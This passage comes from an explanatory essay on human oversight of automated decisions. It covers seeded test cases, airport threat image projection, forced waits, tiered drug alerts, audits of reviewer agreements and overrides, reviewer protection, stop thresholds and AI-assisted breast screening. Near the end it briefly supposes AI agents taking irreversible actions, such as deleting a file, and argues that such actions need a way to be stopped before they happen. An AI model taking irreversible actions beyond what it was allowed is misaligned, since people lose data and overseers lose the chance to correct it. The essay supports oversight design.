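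An agency could instead select cases by how much harm a mistake would do, for example by reviewing every refusal of housing benefit but only some approvals. With either method, someone needs to check a random sample of the cases left out. Otherwise, the agency would learn about errors only where it already expected them.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the security officer doesn't know in advance which threats are fake. The practice, called threat image projection, is compulsory in many countries.

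It should help because officers see threats more often, which counteracts the tendency to miss rare things, and because they find out whether they were right, which they almost never do with real luggage. Airports also use the results to judge officers. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback can help people miss fewer rare targets. In laboratory experiments reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that the benefit carried over to later periods in which targets were rare and people got no feedback. Several other methods they tried failed.

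The airport evidence is weaker on whether officers find more real weapons, because real weapons are too rare to count. It also shows how hard it is to make a fair test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the extra missed threats they had included, the researchers found that 34 per cent of images looked unrealistic in some way. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65 per cent of threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent of those added to bags.

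Officers at that airport caught 88 per cent of the fake threats. If they recognised some by their odd appearance, they would catch a smaller share of real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that officers might even learn to search for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon.

An insurer could avoid some of this by reusing real mistakes, such as wrongful denials that came to light on appeal, with the names and dates changed. Giving each of the agency's three reviewers 20 such cases a month would take six hours in total. The insurer or agency would have to remove the cases before anyone acted on them, and tell reviewers soon afterwards what they had missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test case could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Reprimanding reviewers for misses would give them a reason to override anything that looks like a test.

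### Making reviewers slow down

The evidence for forced waiting comes mostly from laboratory studies, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report results for their 30-second wait on its own. A 30-second wait on each of the agency's 10,000 monthly cases would take 83 hours, a fifth of its three reviewers' time. Locking the button also doesn't ensure that reviewers read the file while they wait.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, which means employing enough people to give each case the time it needs. This costs more than a locked button, but it lets reviewers use the time where they need it. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting reviewers decide whether and when to see the system's output. Nobody has shown that either proposal makes reviewers catch more errors on the job.

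*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Marilyn Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same rules to detect dangerous drug combinations. One hospital varied the appearance of its warnings by severity, while the other showed them all alike. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the moderately serious warnings at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. They accepted all of the most serious warnings at the first, where the software blocked the order, and 34 per cent at the second. The comparison wasn't randomised, and accepting a warning is not always right, but the results suggest that people pay more attention when an alert's appearance reflects its severity.

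Blocking an order can also do harm. Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a nearly impossible-to-override alert that warned clinicians against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). Clinicians who received it gave up the combination after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 14 per cent for clinicians without the new alert. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Making the alert harder to override changed what clinicians did but did not make them better at judging which alerts to follow.

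### Checking the agreements

Many organisations examine overrides closely but barely examine agreements. Auditing both can show how well the review works. Suppose the agency's reviewers agree with the system in 9,600 cases and override it in 400. An auditor examines 100 of each and finds that four of the agreements were wrong and 70 of the overrides were right. Across all the cases, this suggests that the reviewers let through 384 of the system's errors, corrected 280 and introduced 120 new ones. They therefore catch about 42 per cent of the system's errors.

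This takes the auditor 20 hours at six minutes per case. The estimate is rough, because four wrong agreements in 100 could reflect a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. Several months of results would narrow that range. The auditor should judge each case before she sees what the system or the reviewer decided, or she may just agree with them.

An organisation can also ask reviewers for their reasons. Asking only those who override makes disagreeing more work, and in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, making disagreement more work led people to accept more wrong values. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. If the agency's reviewers spent 30 seconds per case on this, it would take as long as the forced wait. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether the reviewer agreed or not, would take about eight hours. Reviewers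 may still write the same sentence each time, so someone has to read the reasons.

Protecting staff who override should make them act on weaker doubts, because they have less blame to fear. A written promise isn't enough to protect them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when an output is approved. Managers could also judge a reviewer's overrides together rather than one by one. If the decisions are yes-or-no, a reviewer whose overrides are right 70 per cent of the time is improving the results, but she may stop overriding if her manager questions her about each of the other 30 per cent.

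Audits and time logs can weaken this protection. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and employers could reuse the data to assess performance. Reviewers who know managers track their time can leave a case open while they do something else.

An organisation can use the same audit to decide when to stop the system, and Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting a failure threshold for this in advance. Suppose the agency's system is normally wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a fault doubles this. If the agency checks 100 random outputs a month and stops the system when it finds ten errors, it will miss the fault in the first month almost half the time. If it checks 400 and stops at 30 errors, it will catch the fault in the first month about 96 per cent of the time, with a false alarm in about one normal month in 50. The larger check takes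 40 hours a month. The agency also needs a way to decide cases while the system is off, and with three people it can handle fewer than half of them.

### Reviewing as a job

Most of these remedies treat the reviewer as someone who checks outputs all day. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked how to make that a job people could do well and would want to do. They held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students in computer science or psychology. Each person first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer.

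Most of the reviewers began by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some said they felt useless or bored. One looked for answers that had received full marks but didn't deserve them. This seemed efficient, but the reviewer felt bad about taking marks away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. A reviewer who feels this way might correct mistakes that hurt people more readily than mistakes that help them.

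The four groups then designed their own screens. All of them sorted or grouped the answers so reviewers could start with the most important ones, such as those of students just below the pass mark. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark because it led them back to grading every answer. One separated finding errors from fixing them, as Beck and colleagues had also suggested. Others added reminders to take breaks and a place to share strange answers with colleagues.

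From these ideas and existing research on job design, Faas and colleagues drew up 12 points for designers to consider. These include variety, clear responsibilities, feedback on what a reviewer's corrections achieved, contact with other reviewers and a manageable workload. The researchers did not test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors, and some of the ideas could lead reviewers to find fewer. Two groups wanted the AI to appear as a character they could talk to, which the researchers warn could increase bias. Removing the accept button also removes the record of which answers a reviewer looked at and agreed with, so an auditor would need another way to identify them.

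### Should anyone review each case?

The strongest argument against reviewing each case is that the same hours achieve more when people test the system as a whole. Correcting a wrong refusal helps one claimant but leaves the system making the same mistake, whereas an auditor who finds that the software misreads one kind of payslip can have it fixed for everyone. Reviewers also see cases one at a time, which makes patterns hard to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital sepsis model whose poor performance had not come to light in routine use. An outside evaluation found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

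Breast screening shows how little some reviews add. In the AI group of the German study, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists still read them and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. Reading each scan twice, at an average of 39 seconds per reading, would take about 3,360 hours, or 168 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the AI group would still have had a 16.7 per cent higher detection rate and 15 per cent fewer recalls than the group without AI.

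A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD went further by using AI instead of radiologists for the first look at every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, reports that AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans above a set risk score still went to a conference of radiologists for discussion.

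One reply is that an audit of a random sample might have found a few of those 20 women, but only a review of every scan would have found them all. Whether 168 hours is too long to spend finding one cancer depends on what else the radiologists could do in that time, and a programme short of radiologists may well find more cancers by having them read other scans.

Breast screening is also an unusually good setting for testing a whole system. The scan contains most of the evidence, programmes have large sets of past cases, and missed cancers usually become known. A benefits agency, by contrast, may never hear from a family it wrongly refused. Its auditors would have the same incomplete file that the software used, so they could miss something a phone call to the family would have revealed.

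Testing is even harder for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing long sequences is too expensive for most organisations. A later audit can't restore a file that an agent has deleted, so a person or a system has to be able to stop irreversible actions before they happen.

The two approaches compete only slightly for staff time. Checking 400 random cases would take 40 of the agency's 420 hours and leave enough time to review 3,800 others properly. If these audits showed that reviewers were correcting almost nothing in one type of case, the agency could stop reviewing that type and spend the time on others. An agency that removed its reviewers first would have to trust the system before it had that evidence.
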